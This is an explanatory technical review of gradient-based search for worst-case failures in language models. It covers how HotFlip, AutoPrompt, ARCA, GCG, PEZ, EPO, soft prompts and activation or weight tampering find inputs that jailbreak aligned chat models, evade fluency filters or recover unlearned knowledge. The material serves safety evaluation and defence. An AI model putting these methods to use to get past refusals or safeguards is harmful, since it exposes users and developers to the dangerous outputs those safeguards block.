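# Gradient-based search in safety evaluations of large language models: uses and limits

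## What is first-order optimisation, and what can it tell an evaluator?

First-order optimisation is a family of methods for improving a numerical score in small steps. Each step computes the gradient, which is the list of rates at which the score changes when each number it depends on changes slightly, and then moves those numbers a short way in the direction that improves the score. The methods use no second derivatives, which describe how the gradient itself changes, and the gradient describes the score only near the current values. Developers train neural networks this way, adjusting the weights to reduce errors. Safety evaluators apply the same methods to a trained model to search for an input, an internal state or a small change to the weights that makes the model do something its developers meant to prevent, such as giving dangerous instructions.

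### Tokens, probabilities and gradients

A large language model works on tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which are often words or parts of words. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as a function that takes a sequence of tokens and returns each vocabulary token's probability of coming next. To produce a response, software draws one token from these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating this until it draws a special end token or the response reaches a length limit.

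The model first converts each token into an embedding, a vector of numbers that represents it. A stack of layers then updates these vectors, and the intermediate values are the model's activations. The last layer produces one score per vocabulary token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The weights, which were set during training, determine every step.

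Every step from the embeddings to the final probabilities is arithmetic, so calculus applies to it. Backpropagation starts from a score computed on the output and works backwards through the layers with the chain rule, giving the slope of the score with respect to every weight, activation and embedding. An input of 20 tokens, with 4,096 numbers in each embedding, has 81,920 adjustable numbers. Measuring their slopes by nudging them one at a time would take 81,920 extra runs of the model, while backpropagation needs one run forward and one back.

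Whether an evaluator can use first-order optimisation depends on their access to the model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes white-box access as full knowledge of the model, where the evaluator has the weights, can observe internal states and can compute gradients. Black-box access allows only queries. Some interfaces return the model's probabilities or scores, and others return only the generated text.

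### Evaluation as a search for the worst case

Let X be the set of inputs that an evaluation permits, and let R(x) be a harm score for input x, for example the probability that a human judge or a classifier would label the model's response harmful. A benchmark reports the average score over a fixed list of n inputs, (R(x₁) + … + R(xₙ)) / n. An evaluator who worries about the worst case wants the maximum of R(x) over all x in X. A model that refuses 9,999 of 10,000 test prompts and always complies with the other has an average of 0.0001 and a maximum of 1.

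The gap between a fixed list of attacks and a search can be as wide in practice. Nasr and colleagues tested two defences against instructions that an attacker has planted in material the model reads. One marks the trusted text with special delimiters, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. A benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded in as few as 1% of cases, while a search that adapted its attacks to each defence succeeded in more than 95%. The search used no gradients, so the higher success rate came from searching itself.

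Any input that a search finds gives a lower bound on the maximum. If R(x) is 0.7 for some permitted x, the worst case is at least 0.7, whether x came from a gradient, a person or a lucky guess. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, describe adversarial inputs as a way to obtain such a bound where formal verification is impossible, and use them to measure a model's worst behaviour without assuming any particular attacker. The bound is only as reliable as the measurement of R. A classifier that labels a harmless answer harmful produces a false bound, and a probability estimated from a few samples carries sampling error.

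Nazeri and colleagues avoid sampling error by treating all possible responses to a fixed prompt as a tree that branches at every token. They explore part of the tree and add up the probabilities of the harmful branches they reach, which gives a lower bound on the true probability of harm. To guide the search, they use a direction in the model's activations that tends to go with harmful text. This direction isn't guaranteed to be a good guide, but a bad one only makes the bound looser.

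An upper bound is much harder to get, because it has to hold for every permitted input, including those that nobody has tried. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, explain this asymmetry in terms of logic. A single input that causes a violation shows that a program is unsafe, but showing that it is safe takes a proof that covers all inputs, which no finite list of passed tests can provide. They also show that a better source of candidate inputs does not remove this limit. It changes the order in which candidates are tried, and so how soon a violation is found, but a search that finds no violation still does not prove that the program is safe. The same limit applies to gradient-based search, because a gradient is one such source of candidates.

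Their theorem covers programs in general, except where a known bound limits the search. A language model with a fixed maximum input length is such an exception because it has finitely many inputs, and an evaluator could in principle run them all. In practice there are too many. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, note that there are far more strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ such strings. They conclude that the worst behaviour found by trying inputs can only be a lower bound on the worst the model could produce.

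Exhaustive search works on toy models. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained one-layer transformers (the network design behind today's language models) to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Four was the longest sequence for which they could feasibly run every input, about 16.8 million in total. This took about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and gave the exact average accuracy, 99.92%. A proof that used an understanding of the model's inner workings took about 2²⁵ operations but guaranteed only 95.3%, and one that took about 2²¹ guaranteed 70%. The shorter proofs give weaker guarantees because they assume the worst about whatever part of the computation they leave unexplained. These proofs bound average accuracy, but a proof about the worst case has to make the same kind of pessimistic assumption.

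Worst-case proofs also exist for small transformer image classifiers. Using the method in *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026), a verifier proved for 77.8% of the images tested that no change of up to 0.03 per pixel would make a model confuse a handwritten 0 with a 1, compared with 20.3% for a standard verifier. When the model had to distinguish all ten digits, the figure dropped to 1.2%.

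The closest equivalent for full-sized language models is the verifier that Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) presented in *BEAVER* and ran on models of 4 to 70 billion parameters. It expands the most likely partial responses first and counts all unexplored probability as possibly bad, which yields proven upper and lower bounds on harm. These bounds apply to R(x) for a single prompt x, so some other prompt could be worse. Wadhwa and colleagues also sampled prompts from a distribution of adversarial ones and certified, with 95% confidence, that at least 42% of that distribution was risky. This result describes the share of prompts that are risky and doesn't put an upper bound on R(x) for the worst prompt.

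### A score that has a gradient

To follow a gradient, an evaluator needs a score that changes smoothly, and R(x) usually does not. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, point to the step where software picks the most likely next token. A slight change in the probabilities either leaves the choice unchanged or flips it abruptly, and neither gives a useful gradient. Carlini and colleagues add that judging a long response would take a lot of computation, because the evaluator would have to run the model once for each token and then backpropagate through every run.

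Both groups get round this by scoring how likely the model is to produce a particular piece of text, which does change smoothly. In the method of Jones and colleagues the search can revise that text along with the input, though for some tasks they fix it beforehand. Carlini and colleagues chose a harmful opening as a fixed target, having found that a model which begins with harmful text tends to carry on in the same way. For a fixed target made of the tokens t₁, t₂, …, tₙ, the target loss is

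L(x) = −Σ log p(tᵢ | x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

where the sum runs over the target's tokens and each p is the probability that the model gives to a token after the input x and the earlier part of the target. Lower is better for the searcher. One forward run supplies all the probabilities, because the target is known beforehand.

If a model gives the first token of a two-token target a probability of 0.1 and the second, given the first, a probability of 0.5, the whole target has a probability of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The loss, using natural logarithms, is 2.303 + 0.693 = 2.996. The slope of −log p is −1/p, which is −10 for the first token and −2 for the second, so the same small rise in probability lowers the loss five times as much for the first token. If a search finds an input that raises the two probabilities to 0.6 and 0.9, the loss falls to 0.616 and the target's probability rises to 0.54. Jones and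 colleagues observe that a model that always picks its most likely token is certain to produce a target whose probability is 0.5 or above. A low loss still does not guarantee a high R(x), because the model may write the target opening and then decline the request.

### Input, activations or weights

The same loss can guide changes to the input text, to the model's internal vectors or to its weights. Text does not allow small adjustments, so methods such as Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) use the gradient only to shortlist single-token swaps and then test them. An evaluator with white-box access can also leave the text unchanged and add a small vector to the embeddings or to the activations of a later layer, where any real number is allowed. The evaluator can also change the weights, typically by training the model for a few more steps on chosen examples.

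Che and colleagues group changes to activations and weights together as model tampering. *TamperBench* (2026) tests such tampering on 21 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Tampering made all 21 highly harmful while leaving them useful for other work.

A harmful input shows that the unmodified model's worst case is at least that bad. A harmful change to the activations or weights gives the same kind of bound over a wider set of interventions, which matters directly when outsiders can make such changes, as they can with open weights. It does not show that some text input would produce the same behaviour in the unmodified model.

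### Where a gradient search stops

Suppose the harm score depends on a single number x and equals 12x² + 4x³ − 3x⁴. Its graph has two peaks, one of height 5 at x = −1 and one of height 32 at x = 2, with a valley of height 0 between them at x = 0. The slope is 24x + 12x² − 12x³. If a search starts at x = −0.5, the slope is −7.5, so the score rises towards the left. The search moves left until the slope reaches zero at x = −1, where it ends with a score of 5. This point is a local optimum, meaning that no small permitted change improves the score, though a better point exists elsewhere. A search that starts at x = 0.5 moves right instead and reaches 32.

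The number 5 is a correct but loose lower bound on the maximum, and an evaluator cannot tell how loose from anything at x = −1. The usual remedy is to restart the search from many random points. If starting points are drawn uniformly between −1.5 and 2.5, three in eight lead to the lower peak, and the chance that ten independent starts all end there is about 1 in 18,000. This chance depends on how wide the slopes of the higher peak are, which an evaluator does not know in advance.

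### Origins in image recognition

The approach comes from work on image classifiers. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used optimisation to find tiny changes to an image that made a network misclassify it, and named the results adversarial examples. When random noise made handwritten digits hardly readable, a network still classified 51% of them correctly, but it classified none correctly after optimised changes about a sixteenth as large. They described adversarial examples as lying in pockets that random sampling around an image would rarely hit, which is the basic reason to use a gradient.

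Their optimiser also estimated curvature. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that a single gradient step is often enough. Their method changes every pixel by the same small amount ε, up or down according to the sign of the gradient:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here L is the classifier's error score for the correct label and ∇ₓL is its gradient with respect to the pixels. They explained the step's success as the sum of many small effects. In a linear model, which scores an image by a weighted sum of n pixels, the step shifts the sum by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. No pixel changes much, but the total shift grows with the number of pixels. On a linear model that told 3s from 7s, the step raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. For a linear model, the step also finds the true maximum, because the slope of a weighted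 sum is the same everywhere and there is no second peak.

Deep networks offer no such assurance, so Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, took many smaller steps. Their method, projected gradient descent, moves each pixel by a small amount α in the direction that raises the error, clips any pixel more than ε from its original value back to that limit, and repeats. They defined the attacker's task as maximising the error over the permitted changes. The one-step attack alone cut an ordinary digit classifier's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%. A network they had trained to resist attack had 95.6% accuracy under the one-step attack, 93.2% under 40 steps from one starting point, and 89.3% under 100 steps from 20 starting points. An evaluator who ran only the one-step attack would therefore have overestimated that network's robustness.

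Mądry and colleagues also checked whether the search was missing points with even higher error. For several images, they restarted it 100,000 times. The searches ended at many different points, but the error scores were very similar, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based methods would not do much better, though they granted that isolated higher peaks could exist. If only one starting point in 100,000 led to such a peak, 100,000 restarts would miss it more than a third of the time.

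Nasr and colleagues recount that algorithms such as projected gradient descent, which need little compute, broke one published defence after another on image models, far more effectively than any person could by hand. Researchers then brought the same approach to language models, where it has been slower, less reliable and more compute-intensive, and skilled people often beat it. Text is harder to search this way because a token can only be replaced with a different token, while a pixel's brightness can be adjusted slightly, for example from 0.50 to 0.51.

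## How can a gradient guide changes to text?

A small gradient step away from the embedding of "cat" leads to a vector that belongs to no token, and the nearest token is usually still "cat". A search over text therefore has to choose among large jumps between tokens using a gradient that is accurate only for tiny movements.

### Estimating the effect of a swap

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used the gradient to estimate the effect of every jump at once. Let e_a be the embedding of the current token a, e_b the embedding of a possible replacement b, and ∇L the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position. If the loss followed a straight line between the two embeddings, swapping a for b would change it by

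L(b) − L(a) ≈ (e_b − e_a) · ∇L

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. Ebrahimi and colleagues wrote the same estimate in terms of one-hot vectors. A one-hot vector has one entry for each item in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the current item and 0 everywhere else, and the model multiplies it by its table of embeddings to look up the right one. If the search treats those entries as adjustable numbers, backpropagation yields a slope for every item, including the absent ones. The slope for b equals e_b · ∇L, so the difference between the slopes for b and a is the estimate above.

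If a prompt has 20 changeable positions and the model's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, there are about 640,000 possible single-token swaps. Testing each one would take a separate forward run of the model. The gradient gives an estimate of every swap's effect after one forward run, one backward run and some multiplication that takes little compute.

HotFlip's main target was a classifier that read news stories letter by letter and sorted them into four topics. Changing one letter in a story about Soweto moved it from "World", at 57% confidence, to "Science/Technology", at 95%. To combine several changes, HotFlip used a beam search, which keeps a number of promising partly altered texts and computes fresh gradients for each. It fooled the classifier on more than 90% of stories, even when success required 90% confidence in the wrong topic. Replacing whole words was much harder. When Ebrahimi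 and colleagues required each replacement to have a similar embedding and the same part of speech, so that the meaning would probably survive, one or two swaps fooled a film-review classifier on only 2% of the reviews it had classified correctly.

The estimate is inaccurate when the loss curves between two tokens. Suppose an embedding is a single number e, the loss is L(e) = (e − 1)², and the current token is at e = 0, where the loss is 1 and the gradient is −2. For a token at e = 3, the predicted change is 3 × (−2) = −6, which would bring the loss to −5, but a square can't be negative. The loss actually rises by 3, to 4. For a token at e = 1, the predicted change is −2, but the loss actually falls by 1, to its minimum of 0.

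A search that relies on the estimate alone picks the token at 3, which makes the prompt worse. If it computes the true loss for both tokens, it picks the token at 1. With this loss, the error of the estimate is the square of the distance between the current token and its replacement, so it is 9 for the token at 3 and 1 for the token at 1. Distant tokens also tend to get the most extreme predictions, so mistakes are likely to be concentrated at the top of the ranking.

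### Testing a shortlist

*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) added the exact test. At one position in the prompt, it ranks the whole vocabulary by the linear estimate and keeps the best k tokens, with k between 10 and 100 in most of the paper's experiments. It then runs the model once with each of them and keeps the token that does best.

Shin and colleagues built AutoPrompt to find out what language models already know. They tested it on BERT and RoBERTa, which fill in a blank in a sentence. AutoPrompt searched for a few extra words that would make the right answer more likely across a whole task. On film reviews, RoBERTa judged the sentiment correctly 85.2% of the time with a hand-written prompt and 91.4% with AutoPrompt's, while BERT rose from 63.2% to 82.3%. The best prompt for RoBERTa was a string of unrelated words that a person would be unlikely to try. The scores come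 from test examples that weren't used in the search, so the added words hadn't been fitted to those answers. Shin and colleagues describe prompting as a lower bound on a model's knowledge, and these results show that a hand-written prompt can greatly underestimate it.

AutoPrompt changes only the input. ARCA, short for Autoregressive Randomized Coordinate Ascent, is the method with which Jones and colleagues search over the input x and the output o together. It tries to maximise

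φ(x, o) + λ log p(o | x)

where φ scores how well the pair fits the behaviour that the auditor is looking for, p(o | x) is the probability that the model writes o after x, and λ sets the balance between the two. An auditor can thus ask for an inoffensive prompt with an offensive completion without deciding beforehand what the completion will be.

Changing a token in the output affects p(o | x) in two ways: the new token may be more or less likely to follow the tokens before it, and it changes how likely the later tokens are. The gradient at that token's embedding captures only the effect on later tokens. For the last token of the output, the gradient of log p is zero because nothing follows. ARCA computes the new token's own probability exactly, since a single forward run gives the probability of every vocabulary token at that position. It estimates the effect on later tokens with gradients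 averaged over several randomly chosen tokens, rather than a single gradient at the current token. It then tests the k best candidates exactly, makes the best change and moves to the next position.

### What ARCA found in 2023

Jones and colleagues tested ARCA as an auditing tool on GPT-2 (762 million parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). Both models are now dated, and neither had been trained to refuse requests. In one test, the search had to find a prompt that made the model write a given toxic comment of one to three tokens. The prompt could not contain any of the comment's tokens. On three-token comments, every method failed more often than it succeeded. There may have been no prompt that could produce some of those comments, so the researchers also calculated success rates using only the comments that at least one run of some method had produced. By that measure, ARCA succeeded in 58% of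 runs on GPT-2, compared with 29% for AutoPrompt. Because the output was fixed in this test, the difference came from averaging the gradients.

When the output was not fixed in advance, ARCA reliably found harmless-looking prompts with toxic completions, while AutoPrompt found none. The audit turned up hundreds of derogatory completions about celebrities, as well as strings of French words that the model continued in English. It also exposed outdated information. For example, the model named Rick Scott as governor of Florida years after he had left the post. Many of the prompts were barely grammatical. Of 100 sampled prompts that made GPT-2 produce toxic comments, about 20 also made the larger GPT-3 produce toxic text.

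An early version of the audit used a neural toxicity classifier as part of φ. The search found text that the classifier wrongly rated as toxic, so Jones and colleagues replaced the classifier with a simpler score that adds up the toxicity of individual tokens.

### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, turned this line of work on chat models that had been trained to refuse. Their method, GCG, leaves the user's request as it is and searches for a string of tokens to place after it. The score is the target loss for an opening in which the model agrees to the request. With their settings, each step goes as follows:

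1. Run the model forward and backward once, which gives a slope for every vocabulary token at each of the string's 20 positions.
2. At each position, shortlist the 256 tokens with the most negative slopes. This leaves 5,120 possible swaps.
3. Draw 512 swaps at random, choosing a position and then a token from that position's shortlist.
4. Run the model forward on each of the 512 altered prompts to get its exact target loss.
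5. Make the swap with the lowest loss and start again.

GCG does not include the current prompt among its 512 candidates, so it makes the best swap it tested even if that swap raises the loss. This can help the search escape a local optimum, but it can also undo earlier progress.

GCG differs from AutoPrompt mainly in the third step, where AutoPrompt tests swaps at only one position and GCG tests them across the whole string. Zou and colleagues compared the two methods, with the same number of tests for each, at making models output exact harmful strings that averaged 16 tokens. GCG succeeded for 88% of the strings on the chat model Vicuna-7B, and AutoPrompt for 25%. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the figures were 57% and 3%. AutoPrompt probably does worse because many positions have no good swap at a given moment, and it makes no progress in a step when it picks one of them.

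GCG can also search for one string that works on many requests. It adds up the gradients and losses across the requests, including a new request only after the string works on the earlier ones. A string that Zou and colleagues optimised on 25 requests made Llama-2-7B-Chat comply with 84% of 100 others. Unlike a string that works on a single request, such a string is evidence of a general weakness in the model's refusals.

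This testing takes a lot of computation. A search of 500 steps with 512 candidates per step evaluates 256,000 prompts to produce one 20-token string. The 500 backward runs add little to that. Without the gradient, testing every swap at every step would take about 320 million evaluations. *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2024) reports that GCG ran at 0.3 steps a second on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor, with 256 candidates per step. At that speed, 500 steps take about 28 minutes, and an evaluation with 100 separate searches takes nearly two days.

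A search can use fewer tests if it avoids distant swaps. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, attribute the linear estimate's errors to distance and apply it only to the 32 tokens whose embeddings are nearest to the current one. They then test the best eight exactly. In the example with L(e) = (e − 1)², considering only the nearest neighbour would have excluded the misleading token at 3. GlitchMiner looks for glitch tokens, which a model cannot repeat when asked, rather than jailbreaks. It does this by searching for tokens that leave the model very uncertain about what to write next. Across ten models, an average of 612 of the first 1,000 tokens it picked were glitch tokens, about 10% more than with the best earlier method. However, because the search stays close to the current token, each step can reach only a small part of the vocabulary.

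### Does the string turn back into the same tokens?

These searches edit a list of tokens, but a user sends a string, and software called a tokenizer splits it into tokens again. The new tokens may not match the old ones. If a search puts the token "exam" before "ple", the text reads "example", which a tokenizer will often encode as a single token. The model then receives a different input from the one the search tested, so the measured loss no longer applies.

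The remedy is to decode each candidate into text, encode the text again and discard the candidate if the tokens have changed. Some tokens fail this check even when tested alone. *Sticking to the Mean* (2025) calls a token undecodable if it does not correspond to valid text, and unreachable if encoding its text does not return the same token. GlitchMiner removes both kinds before it starts.

Checking each token separately is not enough, because "exam" and "ple" could both pass and still merge when adjacent. Even ordinary model output can change when re-encoded. *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* (2026) compared solutions encoded segment by segment with the same solutions encoded whole, and the tokens differed in 13 of 1,301 solutions. In three outputs from Llama models, ordinary tokens spelled out one of the model's control markers, and re-encoding turned the text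 into the marker itself. Strings from an unconstrained search probably change more often, because they combine fragments that are rarely adjacent in normal text.

An evaluator who feeds tokens directly into the model can skip the check and still get a valid lower bound on the worst case over token sequences, but not over strings that a user could type.

### Searching between the tokens

Another family of methods lets the search pass through vectors that belong to no token and returns to real tokens afterwards. GBDA, or Gradient-Based Distributional Attack, dates from 2021. It gives every vocabulary token at every position an adjustable score θ, as Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024) explain in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, and the softmax function turns the scores at each position into probabilities. Since drawing a token from these probabilities would leave no useful gradient,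 GBDA instead gives token j the weight

wⱼ = exp((θⱼ + gⱼ) / T) / Σᵥ exp((θᵥ + gᵥ) / T)

where each g is random noise, T is a temperature and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The model receives the average of all the embeddings with these weights. At a high temperature the average is an even blend, and as T approaches zero nearly all the weight falls on one token.

A blend of tokens can have a low loss even when no real token does. Suppose the loss is again (e − 1)², but the only tokens are at e = 0 and e = 3. A blend with two-thirds of its weight on the first and one-third on the second lies at e = 1, where the loss is 0. Rounding to the token with more weight leads back to e = 0, where the loss is 1, so the text has not improved even though the relaxed search reached the lowest possible loss.

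PEZ, from 2023, avoids scoring blends. It keeps a freely moving vector for each position but rounds it to the nearest token before every run of the model. Maloyan and colleagues give the update as

P ← P − γ ∇L(P′)

where P is the moving vector, P′ is the nearest token's embedding and γ is the step size. With tokens at 0, 1 and 3, a start at 0 and a step size of 0.1, the gradient at the rounded point is −2, so the vector moves to 0.2, then 0.4, then 0.6. Now the nearest token is the one at 1, where the gradient is zero, and the search stops at the best token. Small steps have added up to a jump. With thousands of dimensions, the direction that lowers the loss at one token need not lead towards a better one. When Zou and colleagues tested both methods in 2023, neither GBDA nor PEZ produced a single one of the exact harmful strings.

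Geisler and colleagues returned to blends and controlled the rounding error more carefully. They adapted projected gradient descent, the standard attack on image models, to the weights on tokens. At each position, the weights must be zero or more and add up to 1. A gradient step usually breaks this rule, and a projection restores it by moving the weights to the nearest permitted values. For example, if a step leaves three tokens with weights of 0.9, 0.4 and −0.1, the projection subtracts 0.15 from each and sets the negative result to zero, giving 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The projection removes many tokens entirely. A second projection limits how evenly the remaining weight can be spread. After every step, the method takes the heaviest token at each position, computes the exact loss of that text and keeps the best text so far.

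In one run, the projections cut the choice at each position from about 65,000 tokens to about 10. On Vicuna-7B, with 60 seconds of computing time per prompt, the method had an attack success rate of 87%, compared with 83% for GCG and 40% for GBDA. It completed 28 steps a second, partly because it has no batch of candidates to test and partly because 25 prompts ran in parallel. Geisler and colleagues report that finding good text was still much harder than finding good blends, and that many steps could pass before the rounded text improved.

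### Keeping the text readable

The searches so far have no reason to prefer normal language, and the strings they find are mostly gibberish. A fluency penalty changes the score so that improbable text costs something. Jones and colleagues used one with a fixed strength, but the right strength differs from one target to another. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, tackled this problem with Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation (EPO), which searches with several strengths at once. For a prompt t of n tokens, it maximises

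J(t) = f(t) − (λ/n) Σ H(m(t₁, …, tᵢ), tᵢ₊₁)

In this formula, f(t) is whatever the auditor wants to raise, such as the activity of one neuron inside the model. H is the cross-entropy, which here is the negative log of the probability that a language model m gives to the next token of the prompt. The sum divided by n is low for ordinary text and high for gibberish, and λ sets the weight of this term.

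One neuron in the language model Pythia-12B responds to phrases such as "for example". EPO found a readable prompt that raised its activity to 7.34 with an average cross-entropy of 3.48, and a garbled one that raised it to 10.16 with a cross-entropy of 8.16. Each prompt's score is the neuron's activity minus λ times the cross-entropy. The garbled prompt scores higher at λ = 0.1 (9.34 against 6.99), but the readable one scores higher at λ = 1 (3.86 against 2.00). The order changes at λ ≈ 0.6, a value that depends on the prompts found and so could not be known before the search.

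EPO keeps eight prompts, one for each of eight values of λ between 0.1 and 10. At each step, it makes 32 altered copies of every prompt, using GCG's gradient shortlist and random swaps, and picks the best of the 256 copies for each λ. GCG is the special case with one prompt and λ = 0. Because the search often gets stuck, EPO discards all but one of the prompts every 30 steps and rebuilds the set. The search ends with a range of prompts from fluent to strange, and the auditor can choose among them. A run of 300 steps on 12-token prompts took about 200 seconds on one graphics processor.

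Readable prompts help an auditor see what the model is reacting to. The neuron above also responded strongly to misspellings of "example" and to prompts that combined several such phrases, which suggested to Thompson and colleagues that it detects several phrases and sums the evidence from them. They also note that fluent prompts may get past filters that reject improbable text. Users are also more likely to run into a behaviour if it appears on ordinary-looking text.

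Some findings mean little unless the text is fluent. *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (2026) uses a method related to GCG to search for text that translation systems handle badly. An unconstrained search produces nonsense, which is hard to translate only because it is nonsense. The method therefore starts from real sentences, keeps 50 texts at a time and, in one version, adds a second phase that optimises for fluency.

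The penalty also excludes much of what the search could otherwise find. Thompson and colleagues compared EPO with a scan of 100 million tokens of ordinary text, using each to look for the prompts that moved Pythia-12B's activations furthest along randomly chosen directions. EPO moved them further when any prompt was allowed, but the scan did slightly better when EPO's prompts had to be about as fluent as real text. EPO also has trouble replacing two-token words, since changing either token alone ruins the word and the penalty blocks the change.

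Later work tries to make bigger edits. According to *ADAPT* (2026), *ContextBench* (2025) added two extensions to EPO. One regularly asks a language model to rewrite the current prompts and returns the rewrites to the search. The other freezes the tokens that matter most for f and has a second model regenerate the words around them. *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent* (2026) keeps EPO as it was but changes the target. It looks for readable prompts that push a model away from a particular persona, with f measured along a direction in the activations.

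### Changes to GCG in 2025 and 2026

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (November 2026) still describes the 2023 version of GCG. Most of the recent variants keep the overall loop and change one part.

In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) made two of GCG's choices random to help the search escape local optima. Their version, T-GCG, draws the shortlist with probabilities that favour steep slopes, so a token outside the top 256 can still be included. It also selects the next prompt with probability proportional to exp(−Δ/T), where Δ is how far a candidate's loss is above the lowest in the batch. If T is 0.01, a candidate whose loss is 0.01 above the lowest is 37% as likely to be chosen as the best one. On a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the attack success rate rose from 68.7% to 73.6% when any answer without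 a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but it did not clearly improve when GPT-4o judged whether the answers were harmful.

By contrast, *The Safety Operator* (2026) accepts a swap only if it lowers the loss. It also uses GCG for defence, searching for tokens that make a safety instruction more effective when added to it.

*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) replaces the backward run with a linear formula that predicts the gradient from the model's hidden states. In a one-step attack on the embeddings of Qwen3-4B, this made the attack about 12 times as fast but cut its success rate from 12.6% to 6.8%. A rough prediction does less harm in GCG, which still tests each candidate exactly, so a bad shortlist wastes tests but doesn't produce a false loss. The speedup is also smaller, since GCG spends most of its time on those tests.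 The formula must be refitted for each model and objective.

Other variants keep the search loop but change the position of the optimised tokens or the objective. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) places the tokens before the request as well as after it. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) drops the fixed target text and scores the answers the model actually gives to the current prompt, so the objective changes as the search proceeds.

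Readers can't easily tell from the original papers which of these changes help. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *TROPT*, point out that researchers have tested the variants on different models and under different conditions, often together with a new loss. Their toolkit puts more than 15 search methods behind one interface so that an evaluator can swap the method and hold everything else fixed. *Claudini* (2026) used automated AI research to design new attack algorithms, so new methods may soon arrive faster than people can compare them by hand.

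## What is learned by optimising a model's activations or weights instead of its input?

A model's activations and weights can take any value, so a search over them can follow the gradient directly, without shortlisting candidate tokens or rounding to the nearest one. The result is harder to interpret than a prompt that triggers harmful behaviour, because the evaluator still has to work out what harmful behaviour in the altered model implies about the unaltered one.

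### Soft prompts

A soft prompt is a short sequence of vectors that the evaluator feeds into the model alongside the embeddings of ordinary tokens and can adjust freely. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, placed soft prompts of 1 to 20 vectors after harmful requests and optimised them with the update

e ← e − α · sign(∇L)

where e is the soft prompt, α is the step size and L is the same kind of target loss that GCG uses. All the vectors move at once, and nothing limits how far they go.

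These experiments date from early 2024 and used chat models with about 7 billion parameters. On average, a search for a single request took nine steps to make the model begin to comply, and was roughly 10,000 times as fast as comparable searches over tokens. A single soft prompt optimised on 130 requests also worked on 88.8% of the other requests in the dataset after 30 steps, and on 93.6% after 90. Fine-tuning took 50 steps to reach 88.8%. A response counted as a success if it contained no stock refusal phrase, so these figures don't measure whether the answers were correct.

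Schwinn and colleagues used soft prompts to look for knowledge that a model was supposed to have lost, and checked whether its answers were correct. The model was a version of Llama 2 that had been trained to forget Harry Potter, a process known as unlearning. On 55 questions about the books, the original model scored 34.5% and the unlearned one 3.6%. With the best soft prompt, the unlearned model reached 30.9%, even though the target openings did not contain the answers. However, for this score, a question counted as correct if any of several responses was right. By the same measure, the unlearned model reached 27.8% with 100 responses and no soft prompt, so repeated attempts alone could account for most of the recovery.

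In principle, the search could also write the answers into the soft prompt. A vector of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, can hold 65,536 bits, while a token from a vocabulary of 32,000 carries about 15. To check for this, Schwinn and colleagues optimised a soft prompt on a quarter of the questions and tested it on the rest, where it still scored 28.6%. Longer soft prompts did worse than short ones, probably because the extra freedom let the search produce the target opening without a correct answer after it.

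### Bounded changes to activations

An evaluator can make the same kind of change deeper in the model. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) divides a model into an early part, which turns the text into activations h, and a later part, which turns h into output. The search adds a vector δ to h and looks for

max R(h + δ) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

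where R is now the harm score of the output that the later part produces, and ‖δ‖ is the length of δ, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. As with text, the search replaces R with a score that has a useful gradient. After each step, projected gradient descent shrinks δ if it has become too long. For example, if the limit is 5 and a step leads to δ = (6, 8), which has length 10, the method halves both entries to give (3, 4).

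*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses a limit of 6, applies changes at the embeddings and at layers 8, 16 and 24, and takes 16 gradient steps. Its score rises when a harmful completion becomes more likely and a harmless one less likely. In both works, the developer repeatedly searches for a harmful change and then trains the model to resist it, but an evaluator needs only the search.

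The limit matters because without it h + δ could be any vector. A large enough δ can replace all the information about the request with something else, so the output would show what the later layers can produce but not how the model handles that request. ε has no natural value, and developers usually try several.

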